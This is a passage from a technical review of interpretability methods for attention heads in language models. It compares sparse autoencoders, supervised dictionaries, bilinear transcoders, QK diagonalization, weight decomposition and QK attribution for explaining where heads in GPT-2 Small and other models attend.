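A second test measures whether changing a few features can change one attribute and nothing else. For example, the goal might be to turn Mary into Anne in the activations of a group of heads. With the supervised dictionary, one subtracts the feature for Mary and adds the one for Anne. With an SAE, nobody knows beforehand which features to change, so Makelov and colleagues used a greedy search. It removes features from the original activation and adds features from the activation on the Anne prompt, to bring the original as close as possible to the Anne activation. They allowed two, four or six changes and checked how often the model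 then made the same prediction as when they swapped in the whole Anne activation.

The supervised edits agreed with this full swap more than 80% of the time at every stage of the circuit tested. The task SAEs could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the IO name, though they needed more features. For the S name, the test was uninformative at most stages because the unedited model often already agreed with the full swap, but at the queries of the name movers the SAE edits clearly failed. Edits with the web-text SAEs often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect, and by then they were replacing most of the reconstruction.

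To test whether any large set of directions would have done as well, Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs whose dictionary directions stayed frozen at their random starting values. Such an SAE can learn when to use each direction but can't change the direction itself. Its edits were much worse than those of the ordinary task SAEs, so the learned directions of the task SAEs matter. But the frozen SAEs did about as well as the web-text SAEs. The comparison slightly favours the frozen SAEs, which were trained on the task's own prompts. Even so, it is a poor result for dictionaries trained on ordinary text, the kind one would want for explaining a head's general behaviour.

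The third test is whether the features have a simple meaning. For each feature, Makelov and colleagues looked for a description, such as "the IO name is Mary" or "the S name is one of these ten", that is true of nearly the same prompts that activate the feature. They scored the match with the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the description is true when the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active when the description is true). A score of 0.8 requires both to be at least two thirds. Both kinds of SAE did better on this test than on the earlier ones. Many of their features had good descriptions, and for the task SAEs, keeping only the features that scored at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance.

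An SAE can have clearly labeled features and still be a bad tool for editing the attribute they label. The task SAEs often spread a single name over several features, each of which covers a few names. Changing one name then means changing several features, which also affects the other names they cover.

### Which feature pairs set the attention score

The supervised dictionaries provide the explanation missing from Farrell's look at the name movers. The query and the key are each written as an average plus three features, which gives a QK attribution with a separate dictionary on each side. Leaving out the averages, there are nine pairs of a query feature and a key feature for each position the head might attend to.

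Makelov and colleagues computed them for head 10.0, from the final token to the IO name and to the first mention of S. Most pairs contribute close to nothing. Three do not:

- The S feature in the query with the S feature in the key lowers the score at the S name.
- The IO feature in the query with the IO feature in the key lowers the score at the IO name.
- The order feature in the query with the order feature in the key affects the score at both names.

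The head therefore reduces its attention to both names, and only their order distinguishes them. The IO effect was surprising. Makelov and colleagues traced it to the name movers in layer 9, which write the IO name into the residual stream at the final token before head 10.0 forms its query. The layer 9 heads 9.6 and 9.9 do not show this effect.

The method built in some of this sparsity, because three features on each side allow only nine pairs. But nothing forced most of the nine to be near zero, and other ways of computing the dictionaries gave messier tables. This result is some of the best evidence that a query dictionary and a key dictionary can explain a score in a few terms, though it comes from a single task with features that people chose in advance.

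### What differs between queries, keys and values

The features of the trained SAEs also differ by location. In the name movers, value features mostly encode the name at the current token. Key features mostly encode whether that name is the first or second, or a combination of name and position. Query features seem to encode only the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues interpret this as the circuit's mechanism, in which the query carries the position of S, the key matches it, attention moves to the other name, and the value supplies that name.

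The comparison between keys and values is more convincing than the comparison with queries. Keys and values come from the same tokens, and Makelov and colleagues tried the same list of descriptions on both, so the two sets of features should look alike if the head matched on the information it copies. Queries come from the final token, where the list of descriptions is different because the roles of IO and S exist only once one name has appeared twice.

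The summary for queries is also incomplete. The queries of head 10.0 also contain both names, and task SAEs trained on them find features for names. The features that SAEs find depend on the head and the training text.

### Feature occlusion

The most troubling result for comparing dictionaries concerns the names in head 10.0's queries. The SAEs found a feature for almost every IO name but for very few S names, even though removing either name from the queries changes the model's preference for the correct name by about 0.5. That preference, measured as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names, is normally about 3.3.

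Makelov and colleagues first tried to rule out bad training. They varied the sparsity penalty by a factor of 100, trained for up to 6,000 passes through the data, and used up to 8,192 features and 100,000 examples, more than the number of possible combinations of two names and an order. Many of these SAEs found 216 IO features, as many as there are names in the data. None found more than 22 S features, even though a feature needed an F1 score of only 0.5 to count.

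They call this feature occlusion, and it seems to be largely due to feature size. In the supervised dictionary, the IO features are slightly longer vectors than the S features. To test whether this difference was enough to cause occlusion, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a growing fraction of the IO feature from each query and trained new SAEs on the results. As the IO features shrank, the SAEs found fewer of them and more S features. The result was similar for synthetic vectors made by adding two random vectors with the same lengths as the real features. SAEs easily found the longer set but had trouble with the shorter one. In this toy model, the effect faded when they lowered the required F1 score.

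This is awkward because length in query space depends on the choice of basis, which can change without affecting what the head computes. A different basis might narrow or reverse the small gap in length between the two sets of names, although it couldn't rescale them entirely separately, since several hundred features share 64 dimensions. An SAE might then find the S names and miss the IO names, even though the head behaves exactly as before.

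So a feature's absence from a query dictionary is weak evidence that the head ignores it. If the S names had turned up in the key dictionary but not in the query dictionary, a reader could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the queries don't carry them.

The number of features isn't a reliable guide either. In the same queries, the SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more features, each active on a small group of prompts with nothing obvious in common. SAEs trained from different random starts or on different data found similar groups more often than expected by chance, so this isn't just overfitting. Splitting can also lower the training loss. In an artificial example that Makelov and colleagues built with two round clusters of points, an SAE with 1,000 features reached a lower loss than the ideal SAE with two, regardless of the sparsity penalty or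 the amount of data.

### One dictionary for both keys and queries

A query SAE and a key SAE have separate features, so connecting them takes a table of dot products. In *S3-Attention*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one dictionary for both, so they don't need the table. They want a model to work on long documents without keeping every key and value in memory. They train one TopK SAE per chosen layer on keys, with 128 active features per vector, and run it over the document to index which features are active at which tokens. The same SAE then encodes the queries from a question. Tokens that share active features with the question score highly, with rare features counting for more, and the model reads only the passages around the highest-scoring tokens.

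This assumes that a query and the key it should match activate the same features. To see what the assumption involves, suppose that one dictionary with directions $d_i$ of length one rebuilds both, so that $q = \sum_i g_i d_i$ and $k = \sum_j f_j d_j$, with no negative activations. Then

$$q \cdot k = \sum_i g_i f_i + \sum_{i \neq j} g_i f_j\, (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

Counting shared features captures something like the first sum and omits the second. This could work well for an induction head, where a single feature could mean "D" and be active both in the query at "D" and in the key after "D". But every term in the first sum is positive or zero, so a shared feature can only increase attention. In head 10.0, matching names reduce attention. That reduction would have to come entirely from the second sum, which the index ignores.

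The encoder is another weak point because its weights and offsets were trained on keys, and the architecture doesn't make queries resemble keys in length or average. If a head's queries were much shorter than its keys, the offsets would outweigh them, and most queries would activate nearly the same features. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the two distributions differ and rely on results in the final task to show that sharing works anyway.

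Those results are mixed. The table gives average scores on nine tasks from LongBench, a set of tests that use long documents. BM25 is a standard formula for keyword search.

| What the model reads | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full document | 25.01 | 18.92 | 23.40 |
| Passages found by BM25 | 24.25 | 18.80 | 22.72 |
| Passages found by shared features | 22.60 | 17.50 | 20.60 |
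| Passages found by either, plus the start and end | 24.87 | 18.80 | 23.24 |

Shared features alone do worse than keyword search (BM25) on all three models, but combining the two can help. On a sample from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one text, the retrieved passages contained the answer 78% of the time with shared features, 77% with BM25 and 84% with both. Much of what the shared features capture may be word identity. With Llama 3.1 8B, the first layer alone scored 45.74 on one question-answering test, and all four indexed layers together scored 45.41. Ma and colleagues also compare the early layers to keyword search.

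Ma and colleagues don't compare their SAE with separate dictionaries for queries and keys, so their results don't show how sharing a dictionary affects retrieval. One could test this quite easily by training a second SAE on queries, linking its features to the key features by their dot products, and seeing whether retrieval improves. So far, *S3-Attention* is evidence that a shared dictionary keeps some of the information needed for matching, but not that it keeps all of it.

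### Dictionaries for compressing the cache

Sparse codes for keys and values can also save memory. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with every token and can fill a GPU's memory. Lexico, a method from 2024, shrinks the cache by representing each vector as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary trained in advance. It picks the entry that best matches the vector, then repeatedly adds the one that best matches what is left over, refitting all the coefficients after each step.

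*FAD-KV* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds on Lexico. Each layer has one dictionary for keys and another for values, both trained on Wikipedia text. The dictionaries have 4,096 entries for the two smaller models tested and 8,192 for the largest. To save time, the method searches only the few hundred entries most similar to each vector. If a vector is still reconstructed poorly, the method replaces an entry that the current cache doesn't use with a new one that points in the direction of the error. For Llama 3.2 3B, the method reduces the cache for one sequence from 0.124 to about 0.02 gigabytes.

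Zhu and colleagues use separate dictionaries for keys and values, without comparing this with a joint dictionary. Separate dictionaries make sense because keys and values have unrelated coordinates, even when they have the same number of entries. There is no particular reason to expect a direction that is common among keys to be common among values. A joint dictionary would probably end up as two dictionaries side by side, and searching it would take longer. Even a head that read the same features into its keys and values would need two dictionaries, so the choice doesn't show whether keys and values carry different information.

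*FAD-KV* also doesn't show that keys or values are sparser, because it allows both the same number of dictionary entries, eight per vector in the smaller models and 16 in the largest. It does set different error limits, updating a dictionary only when the error exceeds 50% of the vector's length for keys and 70% for values. These limits correspond to a quarter of the squared length for keys and about half for values.

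A bound that Zhu and colleagues prove suggests one reason to be stricter with keys. Let $E_k$ and $E_v$ be the largest errors in any key and any value, Q the greatest length of a query, and V the greatest length of a reconstructed value. Then the error in the head's attention-weighted sum of values is at most

$$\frac{2VQ}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\,E_k + E_v$$

An error in a value enters the sum directly, while an error in a key can shift attention from one token to another. With queries of length 8, values of length 2 and a head dimension of 64, the factor in front of $E_k$ is 4, so in the worst case a key error changes the output four times as much as an equally large value error. Typical errors may behave differently, and the lengths of queries and keys depend on the choice of coordinates.

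Zhu and colleagues chose the two limits using a small calibration set and don't explain why they differ. Values may be harder to rebuild from eight entries, or errors in them may matter less. To find out whether keys or values are sparser, one would have to set a maximum error for the head's output and count how many entries each needs to stay within it.

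## Can query and key dictionaries be trained to reproduce the attention pattern?

An SAE trained on keys has to reconstruct everything in them, including the variance that the softmax discards. Farrell suggested training on attention patterns instead, and two teams have tried it. A few hundred features were enough to reproduce GPT-2 Small's patterns well when any query feature could interact with any key feature. But when each query feature was paired with one fixed key feature, training could not reproduce the patterns with few active features, and nobody has established why.

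### Two transcoders for each layer

In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) trained a pair of transcoders on each of layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small, counting from zero. One transcoder reads the normalised residual vector and outputs the queries of all 12 heads, 768 numbers in total. The other does the same for keys. The heads in a layer therefore share one query dictionary and one key dictionary, each with 2,400 entries.

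Let $g_i(x_q)$ be the activation of query feature i at position q, and $f_j(x_k)$ the activation of key feature j at position k. Let $u_i^h$ and $w_j^h$ be the 64 numbers that each feature contributes to head h. The reconstructed query and key are

$$\hat q^h = b_Q^h + \sum_i g_i(x_q)\,u_i^h, \qquad \hat k^h = b_K^h + \sum_j f_j(x_k)\,w_j^h$$

where the b terms are learned offsets. Training never measures the distance between these vectors and the real ones. It passes their dot products through the softmax to get a reconstructed pattern $\hat A$, and compares this with the real pattern A using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In its most common form this is

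$$\text{KL} = \sum_k A_{qk}\,\log\frac{A_{qk}}{\hat A_{qk}}$$

In the earlier example, the head's three positions have scores of 10, 2 and 0. If the dictionaries reconstruct the score of 2 as 0, the divergence is only about 0.0004, so there is little reason to use a feature to reconstruct that score accurately.

The sparsity penalty is the sum of the square roots of the activations, written $L_{0.5}$. Under the more usual $L_1$ penalty, one feature with activation 4 and four features with activation 1 both give a penalty of 4. Under $L_{0.5}$, the single feature gives a penalty of 2 and the four features still give 4, so the penalty more strongly favors concentrating activity in a few features.

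Training also uses two auxiliary losses. One computes the pattern from the reconstructed keys and the model's own queries, and the other from the reconstructed queries and the model's own keys. Mixing real and reconstructed vectors ties the dictionaries to the model's coordinates, because the change-of-basis freedom would otherwise let them output queries and keys in arbitrary coordinates. But Wynroe and Sharkey later said in the comments that the auxiliary losses hadn't mattered much. Runs without them still converged, though more slowly and with slightly larger errors.

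Wynroe and Sharkey define a query or key feature as the direction in the residual stream that the encoder reads. That direction stays the same when queries and keys change coordinates, and so does the dot product $u_i^h \cdot w_j^h$. The parts one wants to interpret therefore don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so the method avoids the main mathematical objection to SAEs trained on keys.

### Which pairs of features matter?

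Two dictionaries still don't explain a pattern until we know which query features respond to which key features. Multiplying out the reconstructed query and key gives, before scaling,

$$\hat q^h\cdot\hat k^h = \sum_{i,j} g_i(x_q)\,f_j(x_k)\,M^h_{ij} \;+\; \sum_j f_j(x_k)\; b_Q^h\cdot w_j^h \;+\; c_q^h, \qquad M^h_{ij} = u_i^h\cdot w_j^h$$

The entry $M^h_{ij}$ is the amount that query feature i and key feature j add to head h's score when both have an activation of one. The middle term lets a key feature attract attention regardless of the query. The last term, $c_q^h$, contains everything that involves the key offset $b_K^h$, and the softmax cancels it. This is presumably why Wynroe and Sharkey add a correction for the query offset but not for the key offset.

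With 2,400 features on each side and 12 heads, M has about 69 million entries. A large entry can be unimportant, so picking out the largest ones isn't enough. The two features may usually have tiny activations. They may never occur in the same text, or only with the key feature after the query feature, where the head can't attend to it. Training could even favor placing such pairs close together, since an interaction that never happens does no harm.

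Wynroe and Sharkey therefore learn a mask in a second round of training. Each entry of M gets a multiplier that starts at one:

$$\sum_{i,j} g_i(x_q)\,\big(m^h_{ij}M^h_{ij}\big)\,f_j(x_k)$$

The loss is the KL divergence between the resulting pattern and the true one, plus an $L_{0.5}$ penalty on the multipliers. Training keeps an entry only if removing it would make the pattern less accurate on real text. This solves both problems with reading off large entries, because the loss now depends on the activations and token order.

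### Results in GPT-2 Small

Each dictionary had about 14 to 20 active features at each position. The mask removed more than 99.9% of the entries in M, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000 per layer. Wynroe and Sharkey ran GPT-2 Small with the reconstructed patterns in place of the real ones and recovered almost all the performance lost when the pattern is ablated. The reconstructed patterns also looked accurate by eye, with small discrepancies where a head spreads its attention over many tokens.

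Most of the features died during training. The table gives the numbers that survived, with the number of entries of M that these live features allow across the 12 heads:

| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Entries of M between live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 905,000 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 482,000 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1,510,000 |

The 99.9% figure is less impressive because dead features account for 98% to 99% of the 69 million entries, and a mask can delete those without losing anything. Wynroe and Sharkey acknowledge this and estimate that the mask removes 80% to 90% of the entries between live features. Their counts imply somewhat more, at least 89%. That is a large reduction, but it still leaves an average of 2,000 to 4,000 interactions per head, which is too many for anyone to read through.

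Some of the surviving pairs match what was already known. Wynroe and Sharkey looked at two layer 10 heads involved in the indirect object task. Head 10.0 is a name mover, and head 10.7 attends to names but lowers the probability of predicting them. In both heads, the same pair of features explained the most attention to names. The key feature is active on names, most strongly on the last token of a multi-token name. The query feature is active where a name would naturally come next, such as after certain verbs and prepositions. So the two heads appear to compute where to attend in much the same way, even though they have opposite effects on the output.

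Another query feature interacts with the same key feature and is active on titles that a name should follow. Head 10.0 responds more strongly to some of these query features than to others. Wynroe and Sharkey think this could help explain why GPT-2 Small has several name movers that seem redundant. Each may specialise in some of the contexts where a name should come next.

However, these pairs, like the name features Farrell found in head 9.9, explain why a head attends to names but not why it prefers "Mary" to "John". Makelov and colleagues could explain the preference because they had labelled the order of the names in advance. An unsupervised dictionary that misses this distinction could still do very well on ordinary web text, where few sentences depend on it.

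Randomly sampled features also gave plausible pairs. One query feature is active on months, and its partner on numbers that could be the day. Another is active on invitations to follow or subscribe, and its partner on nearby words for what to subscribe to. These labels come from reading the texts that activate each feature most, and Wynroe and Sharkey warn that this easily produces false positives, probably more so for pairs. They did not test the labels by editing single features, the way Farrell tested "I follow D". Many other features made no sense to them. A commenter asked whether the features mix position with meaning, and the post has no answer. It seems quite possible in a model that adds position to the residual stream.

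The features are active unusually often. With 14 to 20 of the 144 features active at a typical position, the average feature is active on 10% to 14% of tokens. The average would be 0.2% for a residual-stream dictionary with 24,576 features and an L0 of 50. One of the most frequently active query features looked meaningless until Wynroe and Sharkey checked its partners in the masked table and found that one of the strongest is a key feature active only on the marker that begins each text.

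Heads often attend to this first position when they have nothing useful to move, which researchers call an attention sink. The dense feature may therefore switch off several heads at once. The query offset in the middle term above could also make a head attend to the first position by default, but this feature suggests that the context can strengthen the effect. This kind of effect would be hard to find from the texts that activate a query feature alone.

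### Does a layer's attention use only a few hundred features?

Wynroe and Sharkey conclude that a large share of the variance in the residual stream, and so probably of its features, is irrelevant to a given layer's attention. Some of it may be information that an earlier layer wrote for a later one. This information will show up in the queries and keys of the heads in between unless they all completely ignore the directions that carry it.

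The most direct evidence is a comparison they described in the comments. When they trained dictionaries to minimise squared error instead, they needed about 16,000 entries to get similarly good patterns. That is nearly seven times as many, and about the size of a residual-stream SAE for the same layer. But they had tried this only briefly, early in the project, and thought those dictionaries were probably poorly trained. The comparison also gives only dictionary sizes, not how many of the 16,000 entries were alive.

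A second piece of evidence is that the number of live features hardly changed between runs, even with different dictionary sizes and learning rates. This is unusual. When Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained ordinary transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 entries on MLP layers, the number of live features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. If dictionaries for attention patterns settle at a few hundred features whatever their size, the limit could well come from the model.

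It could also come from the training. Wynroe and Sharkey did not reset dead features or search thoroughly for good settings, and a procedure that kills most features early may do so at any dictionary size. An average KL divergence is also insensitive to rare behaviours. Suppose that on one token in a thousand, a head splits its attention evenly between the first position and an important earlier word, while the reconstruction gives that word only 1%. The divergence at each of these tokens is 1.6, but together they add only 0.0016 to the average. A dictionary could miss many such cases and still seem to reproduce the pattern almost perfectly.

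Each dictionary also has fewer live features than the 768 numbers it outputs, so it isn't overcomplete for the layer as a whole. In layer 2, the reconstructed queries of all 12 heads vary along at most 144 directions. A dense projection to 144 dimensions, trained on the same pattern loss but without sparsity, might do just as well. If it did, the result would show how many dimensions attention needs, and the individual features would mean less. Wynroe and Sharkey report no such baseline. I would guess that the result reflects both the number of dimensions and the individual features, since the high activation rates look more like those of a compact set of axes than those of the rare features in a typical SAE.

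The method may also be hard to use on larger models, because the mask starts from the full table. At 16,000 entries per dictionary, the table for 12 heads would hold about three billion numbers.

### One partner for each feature

The interpretability team at Anthropic tried to do without the table. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, describe a method they call QK diagonalization, with the request that readers treat it like preliminary results from a lab meeting. They pass a head's query vectors through one encoder and its key vectors through another, and let the i-th query feature interact only with the i-th key feature:

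$$\hat s_{qk} = \sum_i g_i(q)\,f_i(k)$$

Here q and k stand for the head's query and key vectors. In the table M, this pairing would mean keeping only the diagonal. Each pair is a single "QK feature", which one can describe with a list of tokens the head attends from and a list of tokens it attends to. *S3-Attention* uses the same kind of pairing to find tokens that share features with a question, although its dictionary was trained to rebuild keys.

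The scores then go through a softmax, and training minimises the squared error between the resulting pattern and the real one. Jermyn and colleagues also penalise the query activations, the key activations and the products of the two. They add a penalty, intended to keep features from dying, on those whose input to the encoder's threshold is negative. In some runs they trained on all the heads of a layer together, with a learned weight for how much each QK feature contributes to each head. In others they predicted the pattern directly, without a softmax.

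Without sparsity the problem would be trivial. A dot product is already a sum over matching coordinates, $q\cdot k = \sum_i q_i k_i$, so a head of size 64 has an exact diagonal form with 64 terms. (The terms can be negative, which an encoder with non-negative outputs would have to handle separately.) But those terms are nearly always active and have no particular meaning, so a useful solution needs an L0 far below the head dimension.

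In the rank-1 version, each activation is a single number. Feature i's contributions for all pairs of positions in a text form a rank-1 matrix, the product of a column of query activations and a row of key activations. In the high-rank version, each encoder outputs several numbers per feature, and the contribution is the dot product of two short vectors. A rank-1 feature could represent "attend from titles to names", while a high-rank feature could represent "attend to whatever matches the current word" by encoding the word's identity across several numbers.

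Fixed partners are a strong restriction because they can force the dictionary to duplicate features. Suppose that in the full table two query features, "after a title" and "after a verb of giving", both interact with the key feature "name". One QK feature can cover this if its query side is active in both contexts. But if the second context also attends to places, a diagonal dictionary needs another QK feature, which duplicates part of the query side. In general, it needs at least as many QK features as the rank of the table it replaces, and more may be active at each token.

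### The thousand induction features

Jermyn and colleagues wanted the rank-1 version to reach a normalised squared error of about 0.25 or less with an L0 far below the head dimension, but found it difficult to get both. Adding more features didn't help, although an autoencoder usually improves with a larger dictionary at the same L0.

In almost every variation, all but roughly a thousand induction features could be ablated with almost no effect on the error. Many of these induction features matched something more abstract than identical tokens, such as surnames, syllables in words beginning with C or K, or words for directions. The other features were mostly dead when the dictionary served a single head. When it served a whole layer, about half of them raised attention scores and half lowered them, and their effects cancelled out.

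Jermyn and colleagues found the cancellation puzzling because training was increasing L0 with no benefit. Their penalty against dead features may be partly responsible. They say that this penalty and the sparsity penalty effectively balance to set how often features are active. If the penalty against dead features keeps useless features active, the easiest way to make them harmless is to let them cancel. But this can't be the full explanation, because in single heads the same kinds of features died instead.

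It isn't very surprising that induction is what survived, since the query and key features of an induction head already come in natural pairs. The loss may also favour induction, which often produces sharp attention patterns, because squared error penalises missing a sharp pattern far more than missing a diffuse one. If the dictionary misses all of a head's attention, the error is 1 when that attention was on a single token, but only 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 when it was spread evenly over 100 tokens.

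Jermyn and colleagues suspect the approach failed because a reasonable number of rank-1 features can't describe how attention patterns form, although they don't rule out a problem with the training. They therefore planned to move on to high-rank features. Anthropic's next published method, the QK attribution of Kamath and colleagues, uses features from the residual stream and a full table of feature pairs.

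The failure is not good evidence that attention lacks a sparse description. Wynroe and Sharkey reproduced patterns accurately with 14 to 20 active features per dictionary, for 12 heads at once. The obvious difference is that they let any pair of features interact instead of fixing each feature's partner. But they also used a different model, read the residual stream instead of the head's own vectors, and measured error by KL divergence. Nobody has run both methods on the same head using the same error measure, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the fixed partners.

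### How many dimensions does one reason to attend need?

Later work gives some support to the idea that rank is the problem. Lee and colleagues, whose toy heads showed how matching variables share a small space, also measured the rank of interactions in Llama 3.1 8B. They chose a property such as "belongs to the category the prompt asks about". They then averaged the product $qk^\top$ over keys that have the property, did the same for keys that lack it, and subtracted:

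$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

The number of singular values needed to capture 99% of this matrix's squared size is an estimate of how many dimensions the interaction uses.

For heads that pick out items of a requested category, each of the five categories tested had rank 1, so a rank-1 QK feature would fit these well. Ranks were higher for prompts that put objects in labelled boxes, where the model has to name the box that holds, say, the jam. Some heads find the box partly by the order in which the objects appeared, and this interaction usually had rank 2 or 3. They also use the identity of the object, and that interaction usually had rank 9 or 10.

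If a rank-10 interaction needs ten rank-1 features to be active at once, six such interactions would need 60 active features. In a head of size 64, that is nearly as many features as coordinates. A single high-rank feature could replace each group of ten.

But a total rank of 10 doesn't imply that ten features are active together. The five categories together span five dimensions, but a prompt with fruit as the target category may need only one. In the box task, the objects seem more likely to share a space of about ten dimensions than to have a separate rank-1 feature each, because the rank did not appear to depend on how many objects Lee and colleagues used. If each object had its own dimension, the rank should grow with the number of objects. Sparse rank-1 features might still cover a shared space by overlapping, though probably not efficiently.

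Replacing the key components in the category subspace moved attention from one category to another much more than replacing those in a random subspace did. It didn't move all of the attention, so these heads also use something else. The method only measures properties that someone has thought of in advance. Lee and colleagues leave an unsupervised version to future work, and expect features of different ranks to make it difficult.

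### Decomposing the weights in place of the activations

Two methods from 2026 get pairs of query and key units by splitting the weight matrices. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) approximates a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each unit between the two matrices reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. Splitting $W_Q$ and $W_K$ this way turns an attention score into a sum over pairs of query and key units. With the nonzero values fine-tuned, the method still worked when Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small.

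For queries and keys, this seems like a step back. The default objective is the squared error of the matrix's output on sample text, so it again counts variance that can't affect the pattern. A unit that writes to only a few query coordinates is also sparse in just one of many possible bases, and a change of basis could make it dense.

Bushnaq and colleagues instead train on the model's final output. Their method decomposes each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. A separate network predicts which components matter at each token. Training switches off the other components, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the model's predictions as much as possible, and penalises any change that results. Variation in the attention pattern that doesn't affect the predictions no longer needs explaining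 either.

They applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, six heads per layer and rotary position embeddings. Let $v_c$ be the residual-stream direction that component c reads and $u_c^h$ what it writes to head h. The QK form at distance $\tau$ becomes

$$W_Q^{h\top}R(\tau)W_K^h = \sum_{c,c'} v_c\,\big(u_c^{h\top}R(\tau)\,u_{c'}^h\big)\,v_{c'}^\top$$

with c running over query components and c′ over key components. The number in brackets plays the same role as $M^h_{ij}$, except that it changes with distance. The components are also pieces of the actual weights, so there is no encoder that could introduce features of its own.

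Layer 1 has 15 live query components and 48 live key components, out of 512 available for each. As in GPT-2 Small, queries have fewer than keys. The number of live components in the whole model stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the capacity by a factor of eight. So a quite different method also indicates that attention scores may depend on few directions. But this evidence comes from only one small model, and layer 1 has by far the fewest live components of its four layers.

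Here too, some components are active almost all the time. One query component matters on 96.7% of tokens and one key component on 99.8%. These two interact most strongly at short distances, and ablating the query component sharply reduces attention to recent tokens. The query component also interacts with a key component for punctuation and line breaks, mostly further back in the text. Most attention scores in the layer involve at least one of the two nearly constant components, so a description using only rare features would miss much of what the layer does.

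A query component's effect can depend on the key components it is paired with. One of the rarer query components responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems", but it usually affects the model's predictions only when a word like "it" or "there" comes earlier, as in "it is" or "there are". After "she" or "they", it typically responds just as strongly but has no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to two key components that interact with it, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". The match is crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

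These components only approximate the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept just the components that their network marked as important at each token, in all 24 decomposed matrices, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The decomposition held up moderately well against a 20-step search for harmful ablations, with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions, but after 160 steps the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable. Still, some of what the "unimportant" query and key components do may matter, and the true numbers of live query and key components could be higher than 15 and 48.

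## Do residual-stream features already explain where a head attends?

GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so giving each head its own query, key and value dictionary would take 432 dictionaries. Describing the residual stream before each layer takes only 12. If those 12 already explain where the heads attend, training the other 432 is hard to justify.

Sharing a dictionary has advantages besides saving compute. The next layer's heads can read the same feature that one layer writes, so an explanation can use one set of features to follow a computation through a head. The interaction between two features, $d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_j$, also stays the same under the change-of-basis freedom, which avoids the coordinate problem that affects SAEs trained on keys. Explanations of different heads in a layer use the same features too, so one can compare them directly.

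### Writing out the whole score

The earlier sum over pairs of features assumed a perfect dictionary. With a learned offset, or bias, b and an error e, the residual vector at any position is

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b + e$$

The error is defined as whatever the dictionary missed, which makes this equation exact. Kamath and colleagues substitute it for both $x_q$ and $x_k$ and multiply out. They call the result QK attribution. Writing B for $W_Q^\top W_K$ and leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the score has nine kinds of term:

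| | Features at k | Bias at k | Error at k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features at q | $f_i(x_q)\,f_j(x_k)\; d_i^\top B\, d_j$ | $f_i(x_q)\; d_i^\top B\, b$ | $f_i(x_q)\; d_i^\top B\, e_k$ |
| Bias at q | $f_j(x_k)\; b^\top B\, d_j$ | $b^\top B\, b$ | $b^\top B\, e_k$ |
| Error at q | $f_j(x_k)\; e_q^\top B\, d_j$ | $e_q^\top B\, b$ | $e_q^\top B\, e_k$ |

As with the offsets discussed earlier, the softmax cancels the "Bias at k" column but not the "Bias at q" row. A key feature can therefore attract attention through that row whatever the query is.

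The cancellation is only approximate if the dictionary describes the residual stream before normalisation. Each position's vector still has to be divided by its own scale, so the size of the bias term varies between keys. Kamath and colleagues handle normalisation by first passing the feature directions through a linear version of it.

If 50 features are active at each position, a head's score for a single pair of positions has 52 × 52 = 2,704 terms. In practice, one sorts the terms by size and reads the labels of the largest.

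Because the error is included, the terms add up to the true score for any dictionary, even one with random directions, so the exact sum is no evidence that the features are good. More useful tests are whether a few terms make up most of the score, and whether those terms involve features or errors. Errors in the query and key also compound: if the features capture 80% of the part of the query that matters to a score and 80% of the matching part of the key, the feature pairs account for only 64% of the score.

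An appendix to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to make the bias row more informative, which is to train a crosscoder on the difference between each activation and the average activation at that position in the text. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that rebuilds the activations of several layers from one set of features. Each query and key then has an average part and a specific part, so the attention score splits into four terms. The average query with the average key gives the head's preference for certain distances. The average query with the specific key shows which tokens the head attends to regardless of the query. The specific query with the average key is usually so uniform across positions that the softmax removes it. The specific query with the specific key contains the interactions between pairs of features.

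In an example text, one pair of features had a far larger coefficient than any other. This suggests that a short list of feature pairs might be enough to explain an attention score, but the example covers only one pair of positions. The work's main measure of feature interaction covers only MLP layers, and its wider aim of a short proof of how well a model performs is not yet achievable for attention.

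### Correct answers and yellow bananas

A model has many heads, and most have little to do with any given prediction. To find the relevant ones, Kamath and colleagues start from an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. They train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. The influence of a source feature at position k on a target feature at position q, one layer later, includes a contribution from each head h between them:

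$$f_s\, f_t\,\big(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\,A^h_{qk}$$

Here $f_s$ and $f_t$ are the activations of the two features, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions. QK attribution then explains why $A^h_{qk}$ is large for the heads that contribute most. The team also tried SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the graphs. This is a practical reason to use residual-stream dictionaries.

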